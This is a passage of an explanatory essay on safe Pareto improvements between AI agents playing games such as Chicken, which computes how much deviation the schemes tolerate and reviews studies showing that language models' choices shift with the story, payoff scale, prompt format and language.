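| Both players lose if both agents dare more than | 33% | 47% |

An increase from 17% to 27% is a deviation of 10 points, twice what the bound allows. The bound is stricter because it covers agents whose deviations are correlated. If Player 1's agent got bolder only when Player 2's agent dares, it would turn Player 2's best outcome into its worst, and a deviation of 5 points would wipe out Player 2's gain. Agents that decide independently can't do this in a single game. But two agents that read the same description may react to the same wording, and then a description that makes one bold will tend to make the other bold too.

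### Why the margin is often small

If a scheme changes only the outcome of a clash, the average gain is the probability of a clash times the improvement when one happens. In the example, that is 1/36 × 9, or 0.25. If clashes happened once in a thousand plays, with the same payoffs, the tolerance would fall from 5% to 0.18%. So a scheme that prevents rare disasters can require the agents to match their default behavior very closely in ordinary cases.

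In the mixed equilibrium, making clashes more harmful doesn't leave more room for deviation, because players then dare less often. If the loss from a clash is 97 instead of 9, each player dares with probability 1/50, and clashes happen once in 2,500 plays. The tolerance is then only about 0.8%, and Player 2 is worse off once Player 1's agent dares about 4% of the time instead of 2%. Real agents may clash more often than in equilibrium, and the more often they clash, the more they can deviate without spoiling the improvement.

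The Demand Game tolerates more deviation than Chicken because an unarmed clash gives the same payoff as mutual restraint. If each commission demands with probability 1/4, war breaks out one time in sixteen, and replacing the war payoff of −3 with 1 gives an average gain of 0.25. The countries' payoffs in the transformed game range only from 0 to 2, so the tolerance is 12.5%. Bobbesia starts to lose only when Alice demands more than half the time.

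The token game has more room for a different reason. It also improves outcomes that happen often. About 60% of its average gain comes from mutual swerving, where each player gets 4 instead of 3. But a player who dares alone still gets 5, so a principal who was sure that its agent would have been the only one to dare gains nothing from the token game and has no margin for deviation.

Some principals gain nothing from a safe Pareto improvement, however the default game would have gone. In the surrogate goal example, Alice gets the same from threatening to burn $100 as from threatening to run ads, provided that Bob's agent responds identically. If the agent gives in to 30% of her threats to run ads but only 29% of her threats to burn money, she is worse off and has a reason to go back to the ads. This is true even if Bob's margin is wide.

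Oesterheld and colleagues mention that Bob could also commit his agent to give in less often to default threats. That would make the surrogate threat more attractive by comparison, but it wouldn't make Alice better off than she was before Bob adopted the surrogate goal. They point out that it also has a drawback for Bob, because a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal will face an agent that gives in less often to default threats.

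The same thing can happen with side payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe an Asymmetric Chicken, which is the game above except that Player 1 gets 6 for daring alone. Their improvement for this game raises Player 1's payoffs and leaves all of Player 2's unchanged. They show that no other token game that is isomorphic to the original and based on such payments gives either player more in any outcome. Player 2 therefore has zero tolerance and is worse off if Player 1's agent gets even slightly bolder.

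A scheme that raises every payoff by a fixed amount avoids both the zero margins and the need for a forecast. In one such scheme from the same paper, the players sell an outsider the right to a payment that is larger when the outcome is worse for them jointly, then commit to cooperate behind the scenes. Each ends up with its original payoff plus half the price. In symmetric Chicken, an outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium would pay up to 2/3, which adds 1/3 to each player's payoff in every outcome. But the clash still leaves each player with −8.67, so the range is 14 and the tolerance is only 2.4%. That tolerance is lower than when only the clash changes, but it holds however the players would have behaved by default. Raising every outcome helps most if the increase is large compared with the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

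### Errors along a chain

Derivations of SPIs often pass through several games. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with three versions of Chicken. Removing a strictly dominated action from the first gives the second, and replacing every payoff x in the second with 2x + 4 gives the third. As long as the correspondences are exact, the number of intermediate games doesn't affect the guarantee.

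When the links have errors, the length of the chain does matter. Total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the deviation between the two ends is at most the sum of the deviations at the links. Suppose an agent dares 3 percentage points more often when the dominated action disappears from its prompt, and another 3 points more often when the payoffs double. It then dares 6 points more often in the third game than in the first. On the squared measure that Oesterheld and colleagues use, this error is four times as large as the error at either link.

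The derivation for the Demand Game has five links: four removals of dominated actions and one relabeling. If agents deviate by one point at each link, the total could reach five points, the entire tolerance of the Chicken game in which only the clash changes. The deviations might also cancel out, but a principal can't count on that if every step toward a less harmful game tends to make agents bolder. Deviations by different players also add up. If two agents choose independently and each shifts by 3 points, the probabilities of their joint outcomes can shift by up to 6 points.

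A principal can avoid most of this by comparing the default game directly with the transformed game, without the games in between. But tests usually give an agent a description of a war or an ad campaign. The agent's play may also deviate between the description and the real situation, and usually nobody has measured that deviation.

### The profit in a bolder agent

The deviations so far might have been accidents of training or wording, but in the example where only the clash changes, Player 1 has a reason to want them. If its agent always dared, Player 1 would earn 4.17 on average instead of 2.92, while Player 2 would drop to 0.83. The same temptation led the parliaments to appoint hawks, but it does more damage here.

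Suppose both principals choose how bold their agents are, based on what the outcomes are really worth to them. With a clash worth 0, the mixed equilibrium has each agent daring with probability 2/3. Clashes then happen in four plays out of nine, and each principal averages 1.67, a full point less than in the default game, so making the clash less terrible leaves both worse off. In the Demand Game, by contrast, two hawks get 1 each, more than the 3/4 that the countries average by default.

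The principals do not face this temptation in the token game, because their real payoffs already form a game isomorphic to the default game. Daring with probability 1/6 is therefore still an equilibrium for them as well as for their agents. As in the original Chicken, a player who can visibly commit to dare may still scare the other into swerving. The new incentive appears when the principals' payoffs differ from the ones they tell their agents to act on, as with a surrogate goal.

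Players who can sell the bad outcomes to an outsider have a related incentive to commit first to strategies that make those outcomes more likely, because this could raise the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require that the players make no other commitments before the sale. Deploying an agent known to be belligerent before the sale could also raise the price.

Player 2 would find it hard to detect a moderate increase in boldness by watching the other agent play. An agent that dares with probability 1/6 will dare five or more times in 20 plays almost a quarter of the time, and an agent at the 27% threshold will dare only 5.3 times on average. Even if Player 2 knew the default probability exactly, a conventional statistical test would need roughly 100 plays to detect the difference four times out of five.

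## Experiments that change the story and keep the payoffs

An agent that satisfied Assumption 2 would play a game the same way whether the prompt described a business deal or a favor between friends. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the same payoff matrix with different stories. The models' choices often shift by far more than the tolerances of 5% and 17% calculated above, although this depends heavily on the game and the model.

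### Business partners and friends

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines *strategic robustness* as choosing each action with the same frequency however the game is described, as long as the actions and payoffs stay the same, though the actions may be renamed. This definition is close to the distributional assumption from the previous section, but it doesn't allow the payoffs to be rescaled.

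They turn robustness into a score using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p and q are a model's action probabilities under two descriptions, the score is

R = 1 − D(p, q) / log 2,

where D is the divergence and log 2 is its largest possible value. A score of 1 means the model plays identically under both descriptions, and 0 means it never chooses the same action under both. With more than two descriptions, the score uses the pair that differs most.

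GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Harmony, each presented either as a meeting between two CEOs or as a conversation between friends who want to reach a compromise. The pooled robustness is 0.783, and cooperation is 30.7 percentage points higher in the story about friends.

These figures come from a reanalysis of an earlier study. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the cooperation rates off that study's charts, converted them to approximate counts out of 300, and shrank every effect by 30% as a stress test of their conclusion. The 30% is not an estimate of the error in reading the charts. Without the shrinkage, cooperation rises by 44 points and the pooled robustness is about 0.69.

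The score can also make large shifts look small. GPT-3.5 scores 0.967, although its unshrunk cooperation rate rises by more than 21 points on average. A model whose cooperation rate rose from 30% to 40% would score 0.992. In a game with two actions, the total variation distance is the difference between the cooperation rates, so anyone checking an SPI should look at those rates directly.

The rates come from *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), which appeared as a preprint, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, in 2023. Lorè and Heydari combined the four games with five stories: the CEOs, the friends, a summit between two national leaders, a conference on environmental commitments, and a talk between teammates competing for the same promotion. They ran each combination 300 times per model, for a total of 18,000 decisions.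 One message set the scene and another gave the payoffs. The models had to answer with only an action, within 50 tokens for the GPT models and 8 for Llama 2, so they had almost no room to reason in writing.

The following table shows how often each model cooperated as a CEO and then as a friend:

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
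| Harmony | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |
| Chicken | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |

Lorè and Heydari concluded that GPT-4 responds more to the game than to the story, but in the recalculation, which uses the same data, it is the least robust of the three models. In most of the stories, GPT-4 defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken and cooperated in the other two games. The story about friends was the big exception, and one exception matters less in an analysis of all five stories than in a comparison of two. A principal who needs a guarantee should care more about the worst pair of stories than about the average.

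### Which assumption each game tests

In this study's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 2. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Harmony, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 3, so cooperating always gives a higher payoff. Removing the dominated actions leaves a single outcome in each game. Assumption 1 therefore predicts that the choice in each game will be the same in every story, and Assumption 2 isn't needed.

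GPT-4 fits this prediction in Harmony and as a CEO in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but as a friend in the Prisoner's Dilemma it chooses the dominated action 99% of the time. GPT-3.5, by contrast, defects in 81% of runs as a CEO in Harmony, which hurts both players. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain a choice like this, its answer included the claim that 2 points were more than 3.

Even cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma violates the assumption and can leave a principal without the guarantee. Instructing both agents to cooperate is an SPI only because both would otherwise have defected. If a friendly story would have led one agent to cooperate while the other defected, the defector's principal would have received 10, and the instruction reduces this to 5.

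Chicken and Stag Hunt have no strictly dominated actions, so they test Assumption 2. Chicken is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 2 and 3 swapped, so a lone cooperator gets 3 and each player gets 2 if both defect. The same swap turns Harmony into Stag Hunt, where a player should cooperate only if the other is likely to. In both games, the actions can be matched across stories in only one way, so an agent that satisfied the assumption would not react to the story. Yet changing the story raises GPT-4's cooperation rate in Chicken by 99 percentage points.

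Two copies of GPT-4 that read the business story would therefore crash and get 2 each, and two that read the friendly story would get 5 each. If only one reads the friendly story, it gets 3 and the other gets 10. Lorè and Heydari warn that an adversary could exploit this, and that a model may not recognize the choice of story as a strategic move. So a principal shouldn't let the other side write the description of the transformed game that the principal's agent will read.

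### From a story to a bare matrix

Newer models also react to stories. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on a catalog of AI risks. GPT-5.1 wrote each scenario to fit one of six two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two defense ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played both sides. The scenarios came in three versions: the story alone, the story with numerical payoffs, and the payoff matrix alone with actions called "Action A" and "Action B".

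In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. With the matrix alone, the rate of mutual cooperation rounded to 0% for 12 of the 14 models still available. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 98% with the stories to 0% without them. These models nearly always avoid the dominated action when given the matrix alone, as Assumption 1 requires, but many choose it when the same game comes with a story.

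The story alone doesn't give the numbers, so the models may have assumed different payoffs from those in the matrix. The version with both story and numbers helps separate this effect from the effect of the story itself. Adding numbers to the story lowered the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Missing numbers don't explain the difference for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because adding them barely changed its behavior, while removing the story cut its rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 75% to zero.

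Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences either. When Cobben and colleagues reran 13 models five times on 278 of the scenarios, a scenario's most common outcome came up in 92% of the runs.

Misreading the story also seems unlikely to explain how the stronger models behave. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 identified the type of game correctly 97% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 91%. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find out what the model has inferred about its opponent. Telling the model that it was a CEO making financial decisions did not consistently make the probes less accurate. This suggests that a model can extract the same information from both descriptions and still act on it differently.

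The results for Chicken are the most favorable to Assumption 2. The share of outcomes with the highest total payoff changed by an average of 2 percentage points between the story and the matrix. It changed by 4 points or less for both Claude models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

This is limited evidence that models play equivalent games alike. The figure is a net change over 379 scenarios, so opposite changes in different scenarios can cancel out. Those six models also reached the best outcome in around 90% of the stories, mostly by having both sides swerve. An agent that always swerves plays every version of Chicken alike, which is little evidence of how an agent that sometimes dares would play. A change of 4 points can also use up most of the tolerance when a scheme improves only a rare clash. Some models changed much more. Grok 4.1 Fast rose by 38 points, and the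 small Llama 3.2 3B fell by 47.

The agents' restraint in Chicken also depends on what else the prompt tells them. When Cobben and colleagues added messages or contracts under which the other party would swerve, models often went straight, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. This doesn't violate Assumption 2, because the agents received new information about the other side. But an SPI also depends on an agreement, and a prompt that explains the agreement could have a similar effect, which a test without the explanation would miss.

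The shifts are larger in Stag Hunt, the other game that tests Assumption 2. When given only the payoff matrix, both Claude models reached the best outcome 20 percentage points more often, and Llama 3.3 70B reached it 62 points less often.

A score in a single game can also be misleading. With the bare matrix, Llama 3.2 3B defected in almost every Prisoner's Dilemma, which looks like sound game-theoretic reasoning. But it also went from 100% to zero in the control game, where the players have no reason to disagree. These results would fit a model that nearly always picks the same listed option without considering the payoffs.

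### Agreeing on who gives way

These experiments mostly use games in which players choose once, at the same time, so they provide little evidence about negotiations with offers and counteroffers. The game closest to bargaining is Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Failing to match corresponds to a breakdown in negotiations.

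When Claude 4.5 Opus played both sides, the two sides agreed in 68% of scenarios with the story and 11% with the matrix alone. Across models, agreement fell by an average of 23 points. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, also found that models do poorly when they play this game repeatedly. They describe their patterns as stable across robustness checks, although extra information about the opponent changed GPT-4's play.

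If both sides independently insist on their preferred option equally often, they can agree at most half the time. Claude agreed more often than that in the story version, so something in that version must have helped the two sides settle who would give way. It could have been the parties' roles or something as superficial as the order of the options. Removing it made disagreement far more common, although each side's payoffs still favored agreement.

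This is a serious problem for SPIs. If Alice's and Bob's agents usually avoid conflict because some detail of the situation suggests who should yield, they may end up in conflict more often in a transformed game without that detail. The improved payoff for each conflict would then have to make up for the additional conflicts.

### Relationships and roles

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) varied the story much more widely. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios for every combination of topic, world (real or imaginary) and relationship (allies, enemies or neutral). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama then chose an action in each scenario. Each model saw every scenario twice, with the letters of the two options swapped, so that a preference for the letter A would average out.

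GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time, while Llama did so 54% and 40% of the time. Some details had larger effects in combination. In scenarios about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the setting was the real world but only 37% when it was an imaginary one. Choices varied just as much among scenarios where the models explicitly recognized a prisoner's dilemma.

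However, these scenarios may not all have been Prisoner's Dilemmas. Robinson and Burden told the generator not to state the payoffs. In their printed example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If only the IMF is strict, it feels "frustrated", and if neither is strict, both face "significant challenges". A reader can't tell which of these outcomes is worse for the IMF, and that ranking distinguishes a Prisoner's Dilemma from Chicken. The study is good evidence that relationships affect choices, but weaker evidence about games with identical payoffs.

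Changing only the format of a prompt can change how models play. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, and the researchers wrote this description as plain prose, a bulleted list, or a table. They ran each condition 30 times. When both players were GPT-5.2, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the prose.

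The effect varied by model, with a gap of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Ye and colleagues also compared neutral, moral and risk-focused wordings of the rules, and moral wording increased cooperation most consistently. Changing how the prompt displayed the history of play usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

Over ten rounds, a partner may reward cooperation, so always defecting isn't a strictly dominant strategy and the experiment doesn't test Assumption 1. But the ten-round game has the same payoffs however the prompt formats the role, so an agent with matching probabilities would cooperate equally often in all three formats.

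### Capability and reasoning

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents are less influenced by the story. In Lorè and Heydari's data, GPT-3.5's cooperation rate changed less than half as much across stories, on average, as GPT-4's or Llama 2's, mainly because GPT-3.5 rarely cooperated in any story. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues note that, in general, a model can be robust because its choices don't depend on the game at all.

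In *GT-HarmBench*, some of the largest changes in Chicken are in small models, and most of the strongest models hardly change. The pattern is almost the reverse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Claude 4.5 Opus changes most. Grok 4.1 Fast changes by only 2 points there because it almost never reached mutual cooperation to begin with. The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, came out in late 2025, so later models may behave differently.

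Written reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *SODE* (2026) compares a reasoning model with one trained only to follow instructions. When the prompt emphasized a long horizon, the reasoning model cooperated more often and more steadily with generous partners, while the other model played much as before. Such a prompt may also change what the model believes about future rounds, so the larger reaction isn't necessarily an error.

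In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma receive a signal about how similar they are. Gemini models cooperated in a broadly consistent way at every level of reasoning effort, though more reasoning made the switch between defection and cooperation sharper. Models cooperated less when the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar.

Reasoning may even increase a story's influence, so that a model that reasons at length departs further from its play in the bare game than one that answers at once. Cobben and colleagues analyzed 12,255 reasoning traces from four models. Arguments about collective welfare and AI safety were more common when the two sides reached the best joint outcome, and arguments about maximizing one's own payoff were more common when they didn't. The weapons story contains material for safety arguments that a bare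 matrix lacks.

### Could the scoring be at fault?

Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers grade answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Common automatic grading methods compare the probabilities of the answer options or look for an answer in a fixed format, so they can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. With such a method, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points on a set of science questions. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

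This is a good reason to distrust small differences in any experiment that extracts choices automatically. The short answers in Lorè and Heydari's study could cause errors, and Cobben and colleagues count every answer they can't parse as wrong. But scoring errors could explain GPT-4's results in Chicken only if they reversed nearly all 300 choices in one story but not in the other. Scoring errors also can't easily explain why GPT-4o cooperates more with allies, since the answer format is the same for allies and enemies.

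The benchmarks also differ from the games in that a science question has a right answer, which a good model should find under any wording. Chicken doesn't have one, so the wording can affect the choice more. Even on the benchmarks, some results changed with the template while the averages stayed stable. Human graders working with Hua and colleagues found that on 27% of questions, a model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others.

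### Does the story belong to the game?

A defender of Assumption 2 can accept that the effects are real but deny that the games were the same, because people who cheat a friend lose something that the payoff table leaves out. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about their own experiments in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Theory predicts unchanged behavior only if the agent cares about nothing beyond the stated payoffs, and a story may add other considerations.

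Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues list three reasons why a model might cooperate with a friend: it expects the friend to cooperate, it follows a social norm, or it has learned to associate such stories with cooperation. The payoffs help distinguish these reasons. Expecting cooperation is a good reason to cooperate in Stag Hunt. It makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Chicken it is a reason to defect, since defecting against a cooperator pays 10 instead of 5. But GPT-4 goes from never cooperating in Chicken to almost always cooperating with a friend.

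Caring about the friend's payoff doesn't explain this well either. Defecting against a cooperator gives the two players a total of 12 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 13 in Chicken, while mutual cooperation gives them 10 in both games. An agent that valued its friend's points as much as its own would therefore still defect if it expected the friend to cooperate. A norm of fair compromise fits the results better, and the story explicitly describes the friends as wanting a compromise. GPT-4's explanation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was that a single choice shows how much trust there is in the friendship, even though it had been instructed to maximize its gains. Lorè and Heydari caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model decides.

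So the business and friendship stories may well describe different games. That defense is much less convincing when a role description changes from prose to bullet points, because the format gives the agent no new reason to cooperate or defect. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers state their claim, classify each such change as relevant or irrelevant to it, and register what has to stay the same. Principals could use the same method to draw up the advance list of context that Assumption 2 requires.

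An SPI also wouldn't normally turn business rivals into friends. Aliceland and Bobbesia remain the same countries with the same history, and the oil is still there. The experiments with friends and allies therefore change the relationship more than an SPI would. But an SPI does change how much harm a clash causes, and models respond to that too. In the reasoning traces from *GT-HarmBench*, arguments about preventing a catastrophe were most common in Chicken. If such arguments keep an agent from daring, it may dare more often once its principals have made the clash harmless, even if they tell it to count the clash as a disaster.

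## Experiments that change numbers, labels or language

Whether playing against a friend is the same game as playing against a business rival is debatable. It is harder to defend an agent that plays differently because its payoffs are in cents instead of dollars, or because its options are named X and Y instead of A and B. These differences are irrelevant under the definition of isomorphic games, and SPIs rely on that.

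### Why the unit should not matter

Two teams that share many members have tested the effect of payoff scale, both using the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Its payoffs are penalties, so lower is better. If both players defect (Option A), each gets 6. If both cooperate (Option B), each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10.

Suppose a player thinks the other will defect with probability q. The player's average penalty is then 6q for defecting and 10q + 2(1 − q) = 8q + 2 for cooperating, so defecting lowers it by 2q + 2. If we multiply every penalty by λ, the difference becomes λ(2q + 2), which is positive for every positive λ, so the player should still defect.

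The same holds in any game. An expected payoff is a weighted sum of payoffs, so multiplying all payoffs by λ multiplies every expected payoff by λ and leaves their order unchanged. Totals over several rounds are also multiplied by λ. Dominated actions stay dominated, so Assumptions 1 and 2 together require the same play at every scale.

A fairly sensible agent could still violate this by taking less care when little is at stake. Economists often model such an agent with the *logit* formula, which here gives

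Pr(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · λ(2q + 2))),

where β measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. With β = 1 and q = 1/2, the agent cooperates 49% of the time when λ is 0.01 and 5% of the time when λ is 1. It makes more mistakes when mistakes are cheap. Language models use the same formula to convert raw scores into probabilities, so a model whose scores were proportional to the payoffs would behave like this. For such a model, multiplying the payoffs by ten would have the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

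### Three scales

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large each played ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. The researchers gave the options neutral names and described each agent in its prompt as either cooperative or selfish. Each setting had 40 games and 400 decisions.

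GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the relationship between penalty size and defection was weak and inconsistent. In Vietnamese at the smallest scale, Claude appeared to misread the size of the numbers and to maximize its penalties instead of minimizing them.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that defection is very frequent at the smallest scale, because total penalties there were higher across models, languages and personalities. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding about Mistral. Their description of the game is also confusing, because they introduce the numbers as payoffs, with 10 as the reward for exploiting a cooperator, but then score them as penalties. If the numbers were rewards, Option B would be the dominant action, and choosing it would count as defecting. A model that mistook the penalties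 for rewards would therefore choose Option B and appear to cooperate.

### Ten scales

The follow-up by Han and colleagues is much larger and states clearly that the numbers are penalties. They used ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000, five languages and five models, each playing against itself. They gave each agent a story about a criminal interrogation, told it there would be ten rounds, and asked it to minimize its total penalty. As in the earlier study, a one-line persona described the agent as cooperative or selfish. They collected data from 10,000 games, with 200,000 decisions, in August and September 2026. By their token counts, the models wrote about two tokens per decision, too few for written reasoning.

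The table shows how often each model cooperated at seven of the ten scales, across all languages and personas. The last column shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest cooperation rates across all ten scales.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 43% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 8 points |
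| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 60% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 80% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 43% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 63% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% | 64 points |

Grok mostly defects when the penalties are tiny and mostly cooperates when they are large. GPT also cooperates more as the numbers grow, while Qwen cooperates slightly less. Because some models' cooperation rates rise where others' fall, the average over the five models varies by only 15 points across scales, while the typical model's rate varies by 25.

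The effect already appears on the first move, when the agent has seen only its instructions and the payoffs. First-move cooperation varies across scales by 76 points for Grok, 37 for Gemini, 31 for GPT, 18 for Claude and 5 for Qwen. With 400 first moves per scale, sampling alone could produce a gap of about 8 points, so only Qwen's result is compatible with no effect. First-move differences matter for SPIs because the games in the theory are usually played once.

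An SPI would rarely multiply payoffs by 100,000. A factor of two, as in the token game, is more realistic. When the multiplier falls from 2 to 1, or from 1 to 0.5, cooperation rates change by less than 3 points for Claude and Qwen and by 2 to 6 points for GPT and Gemini. Grok's rate changes by 10 points in the first case and 18 in the second. The token game could tolerate a deviation of about 17 points, so every model except Grok would probably stay within that limit, even if both agents shift and their deviations add up.

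That comparison is only suggestive, because a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a different game from Chicken. Neither study added a constant to the payoffs, as the token game does, or scaled the two players' payoffs by different factors, as the definition of isomorphism allows. Adding a constant could have its own effect on how a model plays, for example if it turns a loss into a gain.

### What the averages hide

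Claude's average cooperation rate in the table barely changes with scale, partly because two large effects cancel. Between the scales 0.1 and 0.25, the average goes from 38% to 37%, but the rate rises from 26% to 47% for agents told that they are cooperative and falls from 50% to 27% for agents told that they are selfish. So at scale 0.1, Claude cooperates more when told it is selfish than when told it is cooperative.

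Gemini reverses in the same way. GPT cooperates more under the selfish persona at the two smallest scales, and at larger scales the persona makes almost no difference. Qwen and Grok cooperate more under the selfish persona at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperates 7% of the time when told it is cooperative and 80% when told it is selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story may be the cause, since a prisoner can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police.

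Any real principal gives its agent some instructions about how to behave, so a test that averages over different instructions can miss most of the change a particular principal would see. Someone who deploys Claude with a cooperative persona would see a shift of 21 points, although the average shifts by one point.

### Do large numbers read as high stakes?

The effects of large numbers on models do not look like the effects of high stakes on people. Han and colleagues note that stakes usually have modest effects on people, which tend to run in one direction within a game and show up mostly when the stakes are large relative to income. This is a reason to doubt the natural explanation that a model treats large numbers as high stakes, as it might if it had learned from texts about people who grow cautious when much depends on a decision.

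Grok's results are particularly hard to explain this way. It cooperates 88% of the time at scale 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. It also cooperates less at 0.5 than at either 0.25 or 1. Both dips appear in all five languages, although the one at 100 is tiny in Chinese. If Grok were responding to how much seems to be at stake, it should not cooperate less at 100 than at both 10 and 1,000. The particular numbers seem to affect its choices.

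The careless agent from the logit formula doesn't match the models' behavior either. It should defect more as the penalties grow, but Grok and GPT defect less. Han and colleagues also compare the language models with a simulated population whose members copy more successful strategies, and do so faster when payoffs are larger. As the payoff scale rises, unconditional defection grows from 27% of that population to almost 100%, while the share of the language models' games that most resemble it falls from 44% to 28%. The researchers present this contrast as descriptive because a fixed model is not an evolving population.

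They also offer other explanations. Payoffs below 1 are rare in text, and models split them into tokens differently, which would fit with most of the change happening at small scales. The companies' later training may have given each model its own tendencies. Or the parts of the prompt that do not scale, such as the story and the persona, may have more influence when the payoffs are small. The model would then resemble an agent that gets a fixed bonus for acting in character. Such a bonus would explain a persona effect that fades as the payoffs grow, but would not easily explain one that changes sign. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

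Predicting the effect matters more to a principal than knowing its cause. If a model only became more cautious as the numbers grew, the principal would at least know the direction of its errors. With Grok, the principal would have to test the exact numbers it planned to use.

### The language of the prompt

Translating a prompt leaves the actions and payoffs alone, so an agent that satisfied the assumptions would play the same way in every language. Here are the cooperation rates at scale 1:

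| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42% | 37% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% | 54% | 84% |

The Chinese and Arabic prompts are flawed because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues kept this wording from the published prompts they used, and they warn against attributing differences between languages to language alone. An agent that took the goal sentence literally would choose Option B, which counts as cooperation. Claude's high cooperation rate in Chinese fits this, but GPT and Grok cooperate less in Chinese than in English.

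The other three languages do not have this flaw, and large differences remain. GPT cooperates 31 percentage points more often in English than in French. Each cell has only 40 games, so differences of a few points mean little, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen comes closest to playing alike in all five languages.

Language also changes how a model responds to scale. When the multiplier increases from 0.01 to 1, GPT's cooperation rate rises from 45% to 86% in English but falls from 75% to 55% in French. Four of the five models are most sensitive to scale in English. In the earlier study, Huynh and colleagues also found that switching from English to Vietnamese often reversed a model's behavior, and that pairs of cooperative GPT-4o or Mistral agents strongly favored defection in Vietnamese.

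Alice's and Bob's agents do not have to read the same language. But changing an agent's language along with the game can cause problems, for instance if Bob's agent normally negotiates in French but the agreement that sets up the SPI is in English. A developer who has shown that an agent ignores payoff scale in English cannot assume that it does so in French.

### How much of this is sampling noise?

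Han and colleagues measured sampling noise for Gemini by repeating the experiment at four scales. Gemini's rates differed between runs by 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 3.8 percentage points. In the main data, moving from scale 0.1 to 0.25 raised its rate by 18 points, more than four times the largest of these differences. They did not repeat the experiment for the other models.

A second control changed the format of the numbers but not their values. Printing three decimal places instead of two moved Gemini's cooperation rate by at most about one point, which is within the noise. With three decimal places throughout, a tenfold increase in the penalties still changed the rate by 10 points. So trailing zeros do not explain the effect of scale, at least for Gemini.

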